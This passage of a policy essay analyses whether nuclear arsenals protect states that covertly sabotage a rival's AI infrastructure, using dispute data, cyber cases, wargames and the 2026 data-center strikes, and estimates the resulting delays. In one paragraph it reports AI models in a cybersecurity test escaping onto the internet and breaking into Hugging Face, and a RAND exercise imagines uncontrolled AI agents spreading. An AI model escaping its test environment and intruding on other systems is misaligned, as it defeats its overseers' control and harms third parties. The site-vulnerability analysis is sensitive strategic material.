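Bailo and Goldsmith's data can also understate an attack. In March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank, almost certainly because a North Korean submarine attacked it, and 46 of its crew died. In the data for North Korea and the United States, 2010 scores only 2 out of 6, because no Americans were killed. The data would similarly understate an attack on a Taiwanese chip factory meant to slow American AI companies.

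Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. When they added a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This would be expected if nuclear powers had shifted their rivalry from open clashes to deniable ones, and it is the best statistical support the hypothesis has. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode with both men as guests, includes covert action, cyber operations, proxy warfare and training other countries' forces among the forms of indirect conflict.

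Proxy war is a poor model for sabotage, however. When the superpowers armed opposite sides in a war, the damage fell on a third country. Burning down a data center in Virginia would be a direct attack on U.S. territory, even if the attacker denied it. Nuclear powers may fight through proxies to avoid attacking each other's territory, in which case Atwell and Logan's finding would be little evidence of whether they would do so. The great powers also have the money and overseas clients that proxy wars require, and might have fought these wars even if they had no nuclear weapons.

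Dispute data rarely include cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Threats and displays of force are meant to be seen, while saboteurs try to make a fire look like an accident or a software failure look like a bug. Coders can record only incidents that become known, and they need to know which government was responsible. Two rivals that replaced border clashes with sabotage would look more peaceful in the data, so Bell and Miller's finding of no extra low-level conflict could be correct for open military disputes and still not hold for sabotage. Beardsley and Asal's data also stop in 2000 and Bailo and Goldsmith's in 2010, which leaves out most of the history of cyberattacks between states.

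Adding covert attacks to the data would create a new bias, because researchers would find only the ones that victims discovered and disclosed. A government that wanted to avoid pressure to retaliate might keep quiet about an attack, so the data would miss the cases in which the attacker's arsenal had deterred retaliation.

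## How have nuclear powers answered cyberattacks and covert sabotage?

Some covert attacks missing from dispute data do come to light, and in several recent cases the victim has publicly blamed a nuclear power. Victims have usually responded with accusations, criminal charges, sanctions and expulsions of diplomats, and have rarely retaliated openly in kind. This could encourage a state lagging in AI, but the victims had reasons for restraint unrelated to the attacker's nuclear weapons, and the United States responded about as mildly to Iran, which has none.

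### Chinese hackers in American infrastructure

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-backed hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon had been breaking into the networks of infrastructure organizations since mid-2021, including some in Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. In February 2024 American agencies, including the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, said the group had entered the networks of multiple communications, energy, transportation and water organizations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

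The hackers were hard to spot because they logged in with stolen passwords, used administrative tools already on the machines, and sent their traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Their targets did not fit ordinary espionage, since a small water utility holds few secrets. Largely for that reason, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

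In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of routers. The U.S. government also published technical advice for network owners and complained to Beijing. China denied involvement, and one of its agencies described Volt Typhoon as a criminal ransomware gang. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had hinted at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva that the intrusions were a response to American support for Taiwan. If the United States also retaliated, it did not do so in public.

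This restraint is weak evidence about nuclear cover, because Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known damage. Washington would have been punishing China for preparing an attack rather than carrying one out, and American agencies break into Chinese networks too. But China could use the access to discourage retaliation for sabotage of a data center without relying on its nuclear arsenal, since a threat to turn off American water or power is far more believable than a nuclear one.

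*Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise on how Beijing might use such access. Members of two congressional committees played the American side in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then attacked the commercial software and IT services on which military shipping depends. In the last round it attacked AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting their data instead of shutting them down. Each time, the agent moved to whatever the Americans had left undefended. It aimed to cause delay, which is also what a lagging state would want from sabotage of AI infrastructure. The players scored points for attack and defense across ten kinds of target, so the exercise is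 better evidence of where an attacker would strike than of how strongly Washington would retaliate.

There is no good precedent for how such access would affect a real confrontation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which examines the risk in a crisis between the United States and China, cautions that existing findings may not apply to such a crisis, because no military crisis between great powers had occurred in the previous two decades.

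### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia has gone further. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have accused it of arson, sending parcels that burst into flames, and blowing up a railway line, and they suspect it of damaging undersea cables. The American security scholar Seth Jones counted 3 suspected Russian attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Transport and government targets each made up a little over a quarter of them. Most of the rest targeted industry, including arms makers, or infrastructure such as pipelines, cables and power lines. His count depends on which fires and cable breaks investigators blame on Moscow, and some cases remain unproven.

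In March 2024, arsonists set fire to an east London warehouse holding goods for Ukraine. That May, a fire destroyed a Warsaw shopping center with about 1,400 shops. In July, parcels containing incendiary devices ignited at freight sites in Leipzig, near Birmingham and near Warsaw. Western officials suspected that the senders were rehearsing an attack on cargo planes bound for North America.

Most of the evidence came from the people who carried out the sabotage. Russian handlers recruited amateurs through messaging apps, often for small sums, and police caught some of them. A British court jailed the organizer of the London arson, who had been dealing with the Russian mercenary group Wagner, for 17 years. In September 2025 Lithuanian prosecutors announced charges against 15 people over the parcels and said the organizers had links to Russian military intelligence. Poland took a year to publicly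 blame Russian intelligence for the Warsaw fire. Russia denies involvement in any of these attacks.

Poland closed Russian consulates, and Britain expelled Russia's defense attaché. NATO began patrols to protect cables in the Baltic Sea in January 2025. No European government has admitted setting fires in Russia in return. In the strongest response on record, The New York Times reported, senior aides to President Joe Biden privately warned Moscow over the parcels that Washington would hold Russia responsible if sabotage caused mass casualties. That suggests the American threshold is large loss of life, well above burned property.

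The Russian campaign looks more like a case of nuclear cover than Volt Typhoon does, because the damage was real and the victims were fairly sure who had caused it. It also matches the sabotage in NATO countries that Schelling listed among provocations too small for massive retaliation. But almost any government might have left such small attacks to the police, even if the attacker had no nuclear weapons. European states were also already hurting Russia by arming Ukraine, and could send more weapons instead of mounting a separate reprisal. Moscow may see the sabotage as its own limited retaliation for those weapons, kept below the nuclear threshold.

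### Does the paradox extend to cyberspace?

*Coercion through Cyberspace*, by the political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, argues that the stability-instability paradox applies to cyberattacks. In their account, hackers depend on deception and on networks that the victim keeps using, so they usually lose their access if an attack does obvious harm. Obvious harm also gives the victim a reason to find the culprit and punish it by any means, including military force. Attackers who expect this keep their operations small. Theft, spying and harassment are therefore common online, while very destructive attacks are rare.

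Lindsay has separately argued that anonymity protects small attacks better than large ones. A government will put little effort into tracing a minor theft, but it will assign its best investigators and spies to an attack that blacks out a city, and a large operation leaves more evidence.

In this account the victim's power restrains the attacker, whereas under nuclear cover the attacker's power restrains the victim. Either could produce a record of many small attacks and few large ones, so we can't tell from the record alone which is at work. The difference matters a great deal to a lagging state because, if Lindsay and Gartzke are right about why large attacks are rare, ruining a major training run would go beyond what rivals tolerate.

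A simpler explanation is that victims let cyberattacks pass because the attacks do little harm. It draws heavily on Gartzke's earlier article *The Myth of Cyberwar*, which argues that cyberwar by itself cannot achieve conquest or, in most cases, coercion. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) sets out further reasons for restraint from other scholars, none of which depends on nuclear weapons. The physical effects of hacking tend to be brief. Hacking tools are hard to build and maintain, which makes them poorly suited to putting pressure on other states. Cyberattacks arouse weaker emotions than open force. And because civilian and military users share networks, states may hesitate to damage systems they also rely on.

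Erica Lonergan notes in an Atlantic Council discussion that practitioners and academics long assumed cyber operations were dangerously escalatory. Statistical work, surveys and war games began to change their minds only recently. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jervis and Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, argue that cyber operations can act as a pressure-release valve in peacetime, but that their effects may be quite different once a crisis makes war look near.

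The low-harm explanation may also fit AI infrastructure badly. Schneider explains that a network with many small nodes and many routes between them, such as the internet, can keep working after losing many nodes, while one that runs through a few large hubs can fail after an isolated attack. Past cyberattacks may have been easy to forgive partly because they struck networks that could absorb the damage, whereas frontier AI depends on a few very large data centers and even fewer chip factories.

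### Restraint toward attackers without the bomb

Several cyberattacks have done serious harm and still met a weak response. Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, asks why the United States tolerates such attacks. Her main example is NotPetya, malware that Russia released against Ukrainian companies in June 2017. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall its entire IT infrastructure, and FedEx and the drug maker Merck also had heavy losses. The US government blamed Russia, called the attack the most destructive cyberattack in history and promised consequences. It then sanctioned 5 Russian organizations and 19 individuals, in a package that also covered election interference and other hacks. Some of those sanctioned already faced sanctions or criminal charges.

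American officials have criticized their government's response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election as too weak. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later wrote that he did not think it was commensurate with what Russia had done. Another senior official said, "I feel like we sort of choked." Britain's response to the WannaCry malware was milder still. The attack disrupted 80 hospital trusts and forced the cancellation of about 20,000 appointments and operations, but the government's only known response was to publicly blame and condemn North Korea.

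Kaminska's explanation is risk aversion. American policymakers worry about blaming the wrong state, and about malware sent in reply, which could spread to bystanders, come back to the United States or start an exchange of attacks in which a heavily networked country has the most to lose. The escalation she describes would take place through computer networks and would worry a government facing any capable hacker.

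Iran offers a useful comparison because it has never had nuclear weapons. Between 2011 and 2013 it attacked the websites of American banks, which the US National Security Agency interpreted as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear program (presumably including the Stuxnet malware). The United States responded publicly by bringing criminal charges against seven Iranians in 2016.

| Attack | Accused state | Nuclear-armed | Known harm | Main public response |
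|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2011–13 | Iran | No | Websites disrupted | US criminal charges |
| US election, 2016 | Russia | Yes | Stolen emails leaked | US sanctions and expulsions |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | Yes | $4–8 billion | Accusation; US criminal charges |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Yes | About $10 billion | Accusation, then sanctions |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023 | China | Yes | None known | Malware removed; warnings |
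| Parcel fires, 2024 | Russia | Yes | Fires at three freight sites | Arrests and prosecutions |

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so they cannot explain Washington's mild response to its attacks. If Washington was about as mild with nuclear-armed states, their weapons may have given them little extra protection. The comparison is rough, because Iran's attacks did much less damage than NotPetya, and a nuclear arsenal might matter only when an attack does enough damage to tempt a government to use force.

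By the NSA's reading, Iran, as the victim, hit back at the United States, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. As Kurita would expect, that arsenal did not deter a proportionate reply.

Washington may also be less tolerant now. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes an American ambition to move from restraint to a more proactive approach. It isn't clear that hitting back works. The Washington Post reported on a Cato Institute study in which Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded that "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." The Post also cited scholars who defend the new approach, arguing that disabling a hacker's infrastructure can prevent the next attack even if it deters nobody.

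### What survey respondents choose

Real cases differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, so researchers have turned to experiments. In a survey of about 1,000 people, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks that had the same effects but used different means, and asked how the United States should respond. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks, people were less likely to support retaliation against a cyberattack than against a physical attack that did the same harm.

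Kreps and Schneider found that responses differed by means of attack even when the effects were equal, which counts against the idea that modest effects explain everything. A nuclear arsenal can't explain the difference either, because the attacker has the same arsenal whichever means it uses. *Responding to Uncertainty* finds the reason unclear. People have similar psychological reactions to cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism, and their concern about cybersecurity is low and hard to shift. The scale of an attack seems to affect support for retaliation.

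For a lagging state, the result implies that corrupting a rival's software would be safer than blowing up its electrical transformers, even if both caused the same delay. But the survey is weak evidence of how a president would react, because a president has briefings, advisers and a reputation to protect, and few respondents know what a lost training run is worth.

Other surveys and games show a similar reluctance to escalate. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reported a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred more escalatory options. In the accompanying games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys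 that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond to a crisis without military force.

If foreign leaders react to cyberattacks as mildly as survey respondents do, hacking could also give a victim of sabotage a limited way to respond, with less risk of escalation. The same mild reaction makes cyber sabotage attractive to a lagging state.

### A wargame between nuclear powers

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame about attacks on nuclear command systems, played by 580 people in 115 teams at sites that included the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in conflict with an equally strong nuclear neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and seized it. In the second, it invaded and was considering the first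 use of nuclear weapons.

The researchers randomly chose which teams had a secret way to hack into the neighbor's nuclear command system and block a launch, and which teams learned that the neighbor could do this to them. Some teams were in both groups and some in neither.

| Result | Could hack only | Could hack and be hacked | Could be hacked only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
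| Used the hack, scenario 1 | 45% | About half that | – | – |
| Used the hack, scenario 2 | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Teams became bolder when they could hack, but mostly not when they feared being hacked. Many combined the hack with air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbor's nuclear weapons. Players considered the hack covert and less escalatory than other options, and they trusted it despite instructions warning that nobody knew how long it would last. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams that had no cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

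A lagging state might be overconfident in the same way about hacking a data center. The players' own vulnerability held some of them back in the first scenario but almost none in the second, when the stakes were higher. A government that believed it was about to lose the AI race would be closer to the second scenario.

In the first scenario, about 60 percent of players on teams that could be hacked but could not hack their rival said the vulnerability made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. One doubted whether the team's deterrent was real. A state that fears a rival's AI could break into its command system may have similar doubts about the arsenal it is counting on for protection, and would take a larger risk by sabotaging that rival. Some teams reacted more dangerously, giving junior commanders authority to launch or automating the decision so that a hack could not disarm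 them. That could make the rival more cautious, but it would also raise the chance of accidental nuclear war.

Cyberattacks on ordinary targets were common even in the first scenario, where 30 percent of the games included one on civilian targets and 40 percent included one on military targets. No team used a nuclear weapon in that scenario. This pattern of frequent low-level attacks under a nuclear standoff resembles the paradox. But Schneider and colleagues weren't testing whether players would have hacked less without nuclear weapons, and their design can't answer that because every state in the game had them. The game also had no live opponent, so no team had to face the consequences of its plan, and the researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one would probably be.

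### When nobody knows who did it

*Infinite Potential*, a RAND study (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), reports four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants faced an unidentified attacker. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the American cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Seven of the participants were current or former senior officials, and the others were government staff and policy analysts.

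The exercise opened with a huge cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

Participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war that required an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these options as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. Without knowing the culprit, they could agree only on defensive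 measures, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favor more aggressive responses.

The participants who blamed China wanted to respond forcefully even though China is a nuclear power, which counts against the hypothesis. But the attack had killed people, and participants in a two-hour exercise risk less by recommending force than advisers in a real crisis do. The obstacle to a forceful response was doubt about who had carried out the attack.

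A milder version of that scenario has since happened. In July 2026, CSIS notes, OpenAI disclosed that AI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had gotten onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. The intruder was another company's software, and no foreign government was involved. A government that retaliates quickly for the next such intrusion may hit the wrong country.

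### Why attribution hides the arsenal's effect

After a data center fails, its owner first has to establish that sabotage caused the failure. Investigators then have to trace the attack to particular people or machines, connect those to a state, and decide whether that state's leaders ordered it. Each step takes time. NotPetya struck in June 2017, and the United States formally blamed Russia in February 2018 and imposed sanctions a month later. Kaminska notes that a reply may no longer be viable by the time a cautious government is sure. She also cites Schelling's view that a reprisal works only if the enemy can connect it to its own earlier act. A strike eight months late may look like a new attack. India's reply in May 2025 looked like one to Pakistanis whose government had denied launching drones.

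Doubt about who is responsible for an attack also weakens public support for retaliation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports this effect for economic, diplomatic and military retaliation in an experiment with 2,025 Americans. Allies got more benefit of the doubt than other suspects, so China or Russia would get little from Americans.

War on the Rocks adds that secrecy makes retaliation hard to threaten in advance. A state can test a missile in public to show that it works, but if it demonstrates a cyber weapon, its rivals can find and fix the flaw it exploits.

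An attacker can therefore be safe without nuclear weapons. In the earlier worked example, sabotage would be worthwhile without an arsenal if the victim's chance of identifying the attacker fell from 0.6 to below 0.25 (50 ÷ 200).

This would be easy to allow for if anonymity and nuclear weapons worked separately, but an arsenal can also affect how much proof the victim demands. Suppose the victim is considering a heavy strike on its main suspect. Let *c* be its confidence that the suspect is guilty, *B* the benefit of punishing the guilty state, *L* the loss from hitting an innocent one, and *E* the expected cost of nuclear escalation. The strike is worthwhile if

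cB − (1 − c)L − E > 0,

which means

c > (L + E) / (B + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* and *L* are both 100. Against a suspect without nuclear weapons, *E* is zero and the victim needs to be more than 50 percent sure to strike. Against a nuclear power, with *E* at 60, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If investigators never get beyond 70 percent, the victim would strike only the suspect without nuclear weapons. Its officials could then truthfully say that the evidence against the nuclear power was too weak, and a historian relying on their statements would attribute the victim's restraint to the attacker's secrecy.

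## How much could sabotage slow a rival's AI program?

A saboteur that escapes punishment still gains little if its rival loses only a few days. Figures from 2025 and 2026 suggest that wrecking a leading AI company's largest site would set its work back by about two weeks to five months. The delay depends mostly on how much of its computing the company keeps there and how fast new chips arrive. Stopping the supply of new chips could delay the company longer, but a state could hardly do that quietly.

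### What a saboteur could attack

An AI program needs large data centers, electricity, chips, trained models and staff. These differ in how much a single attack could destroy and how quickly the owner could replace what was lost.

Most of the largest data centers are in the United States. In late 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, was tracking 99 sites. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts of capacity and as much computing power as 1.475 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The five largest sites, all American, had about 28 percent of the capacity of the 99. Their share of the world's AI computing was much smaller. *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch's notes on the same data, estimates that the tracked sites held only about 26 percent of the world total in March 2026.

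Companies differ greatly in how much of their computing they keep in one place. The table compares each developer's estimated computing at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with the largest site Epoch AI lists for that developer at about the same time.

| Developer | Computing, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Largest site | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
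| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Abilene, Texas: 250,000 | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany, Ohio: 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle, Indiana: 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Prometheus, Ohio: 410,000 (January 2026) | 41% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Colossus 2, Memphis: 280,000 | 46% |

These shares are rough. Epoch puts Anthropic's total between 0.84 and 1.72 million, so New Carlisle could have held from 27 to 56 percent of it. OpenAI also shared a larger site in Atlanta with Microsoft. SpaceXAI was the most exposed, with about nine-tenths of its computing in two Memphis sites.

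The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

A company that lost a site could try to rent chips elsewhere. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 30 percent of the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by then. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total. Most of those chips were already in use, so a cloud company would have to delay other customers' work to help, which the US government might well ask it to do in a national emergency.

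Losing electricity stops a data center but doesn't necessarily damage the machines inside. Backup generators cover short gaps, and grid crews can often restore supply in hours by rerouting power, though a large transformer can take a year or more to replace.

Chip production has the fewest substitutes. Besides ASML, it depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and on three companies that make nearly all the specialized memory they use. But chips a company already owns keep working when a factory stops, so the damage would appear only gradually.

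A trained model is a file, and its owner can keep copies in several places. To eliminate the model, a saboteur would have to find and destroy every copy. A lagging state would usually gain more by stealing a copy, which it could then use.

Attacks on staff have a precedent in Iran, where assassins killed several nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Iran blamed Israel, and its nuclear program continued. A state that killed AI researchers would lose the main advantage of sabotage, which is that the victim can treat it as property damage.

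### The data center strikes of 2026

The best evidence of how much damage an attack does to a data center, and how long recovery takes, comes from strikes by Iran, Russia and Ukraine in two separate wars in 2026. None of these strikes was covert sabotage by a country that lagged in AI and relied on its nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons. Russia has them and lags in AI, but it was openly at war with Ukraine, which is not an AI leader.

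The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. In the early hours of 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported at the time that it was not certain Iran had aimed at AWS. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. Banking apps and company systems across the region failed.

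Recovery has been slow. In April, disruption to a second group of data centers took the whole Bahrain region offline. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the first strike. Most customers had copied their work to other regions before the April failure and kept running there.

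Iran also threatened the Stargate site near Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI was to be the first tenant. On 3 April a military spokesman warned in a video that American-linked technology sites in the region would face "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The site was still under construction, and nobody has reported a strike on it.

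The threat, together with the attacks on AWS, may have delayed the project anyway. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, and the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites. Epoch AI had expected the site to hold 2 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Iran's top security official repeated the threat in late November. Any state could try to slow construction in an exposed place this way, but an open threat gives up deniability and is much less likely to work against a site in Memphis than one in Abu Dhabi.

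Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centers intensified in September. On 23 September, a drone attack on Kyiv disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households. Russia's defense ministry claimed two of the data centers hit that day and alleged that they served Ukraine's military and security agencies. The Kyiv Independent could not verify that allegation (*Russia's latest target*). Over the next three days, Russian strikes destroyed a data center housing equipment for the hosting company MiroHost and knocked out Cosmonova's data center on the second hit. One provider had most of its customers back online within about two hours (Antoniuk 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*).

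Ukraine retaliated in kind, with drone strikes on three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attacks but said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." As Kurita would predict, Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter a proportionate reply. The two countries were already fighting a major war, so the strikes are weak evidence of what Ukraine would have risked in peacetime.

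Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. The strikes interrupted banking apps and a bus company's online ticket sales, and the Vladimir strike alone disrupted more than 80 services. Yandex's cloud disruption officially lasted until 18 November, but key services were running again by 23 October, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The rest belonged to customers who had no backups on the platform and whose data was on badly damaged equipment, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

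Yandex's AI work was probably disrupted for longer. Two of the three supercomputers it uses to develop its models were at Sasovo. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News, citing an investigation by T-invariant, reported in *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) that all three had stopped indefinitely. It said that cleaning soot from the servers could take up to half a year, and that replacing the damaged Nvidia A100 chips could take years because sanctions stop Russia from buying them freely. Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* reported that replacement equipment would take up to half a year to arrive. UA.News has an obvious interest in reporting a long delay, and nobody outside Yandex has inspected the machines.

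| Target | Date | War | State of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | 1 March | US and Israel against Iran | One of three zones beyond recovery in September |
| AWS, Bahrain | March and April | US and Israel against Iran | Whole region down in September; next update in early 2027 |
| Kyiv data centers | 23–26 September | Russia against Ukraine | From two hours for one provider to total loss for others |
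| Yandex, three sites | 8–11 October | Russia against Ukraine | Key cloud services back in 15 days; AI supercomputers perhaps half a year or more |

Customers and cloud services recovered much faster than buildings and machines did, because copies of data and software can be used anywhere there are spare computers. An AI developer would recover more slowly than a bank or a bus company, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, often in one place. The same fire would also delay a sanctioned, lagging state longer than it would delay the leader. An American company that lost its chips could order more, while Yandex has to find chips that the United States does not want it to have.

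The sites hit in 2026 were also small for frontier AI. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* put the Vladimir site at 40 to 50 megawatts, at most about one twenty-fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. A campus as large as Colossus 2 is easier to hit, but one fire is unlikely to destroy all of it.

### Stuxnet and its disputed effect

The best-studied case of covert delay is Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The malware changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings, and for months Iran's engineers had no reason to suspect an attack. Security researchers found it in June 2010.

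International inspectors saw Iran remove about 1,000 centrifuges in the winter of 2009–10. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that Stuxnet was a likely cause. In a 2012 reconstruction of the operation, the New York Times journalist David Sanger wrote that about 5,000 centrifuges had been running at the time, so Iran lost perhaps a fifth of them.

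Experts disagree about how much Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear program. Sanger reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka judged the evidence of damage inconclusive in the RUSI Journal in 2013. She called the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed, and suggested that on balance it may have helped Iran.

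The estimates differ widely because they measure different things. Iran produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, so the sabotage looks like a failure if judged by output. The officials were presumably comparing Iran's progress with what it would have achieved without the attack, which nobody can observe. Iran's centrifuges also often broke on their own, and sanctions made good parts hard to find. A government that sabotaged an AI company would have the same trouble telling whether its attack or an ordinary research failure had delayed a model.

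Stuxnet also reversed the roles in the AI hypothesis, because two states with nuclear weapons (Israel has never acknowledged its own) attacked one that had none, to stop it from catching up. It is therefore good evidence of how much sabotage can delay a program, but poor evidence of whether nuclear weapons shield a saboteur from retaliation.

### Turning lost computing into months of delay

A simple calculation shows how a loss of computing becomes a delay. Let

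- S be the share of a company's computing that an attack destroys,
- T be the number of months before the company replaces it, and
- G be the factor by which the company's computing grows each year.

The work lost, measured in months of the company's full computing on the day of the attack, is

S × T.

A company that loses 40 percent of its computing for six months loses 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months of work. But its computing will have grown in the meantime, so it can make up the lost work faster than it would have done it originally. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the time needed to catch up after the repair is about

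(S × T) ÷ G^(T/12).

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so G is 4 here. At that rate, the fleet would double in six months, and the 2.4 months of lost work would then take about 1.2 months to make up.

The first two values of S in the table are roughly OpenAI's exposure at Abilene and Anthropic's at New Carlisle. The third is an extreme case in which a company loses everything. The replacement times are based on evidence from 2026, which was half a year for replacement equipment at Yandex and at least about a year for AWS in Bahrain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company with access to chips should rarely need longer.

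| Share lost (S) | Months to replace (T) | Months of work lost, no growth | Months to catch up, computing quadrupling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 14% | 12 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 12 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 100% | 12 | 12 | 3 |

In the last column, a repair that takes a year delays the company no more than one that takes six months, because the company's computing grows so fast. After a year it has four times as much computing as it had on the day of the attack, and the chips it lost would have been a small part of that.

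The true figure could be higher or lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users. A company with that split could lose up to half of its computing without slowing research, if it was willing to cut off customers. If it protected its customers, the loss to research and the resulting delay would be twice as large as if it spread the cuts evenly. If the sabotage interrupted a training run that the company could not move, that model might be delayed by the whole repair time, whatever the site's share of the company's computing.

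Growth might also slow, because the company would need chips for both repairs and expansion. The no-growth column covers the case where nothing new arrives during repairs. The most likely delay would be between 1.2 and 4.8 months for a company like Anthropic, and between two weeks and two months for one like OpenAI. Both ranges assume that the attack destroys the entire site.

Stuxnet is a useful check on the method. If Iran lost a fifth of its running centrifuges and took six months to replace them, it lost 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of enrichment. The American officials' lowest estimate of the delay was 15 times as long. That estimate could be right only if the attack did much more than break machines, for example by making Iran expand more slowly or leaving engineers unable to trust their instruments. An AI company that found an intruder in its training software might likewise spend longer checking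 everything else than repairing what the intruder had touched. The formula leaves out that checking time.

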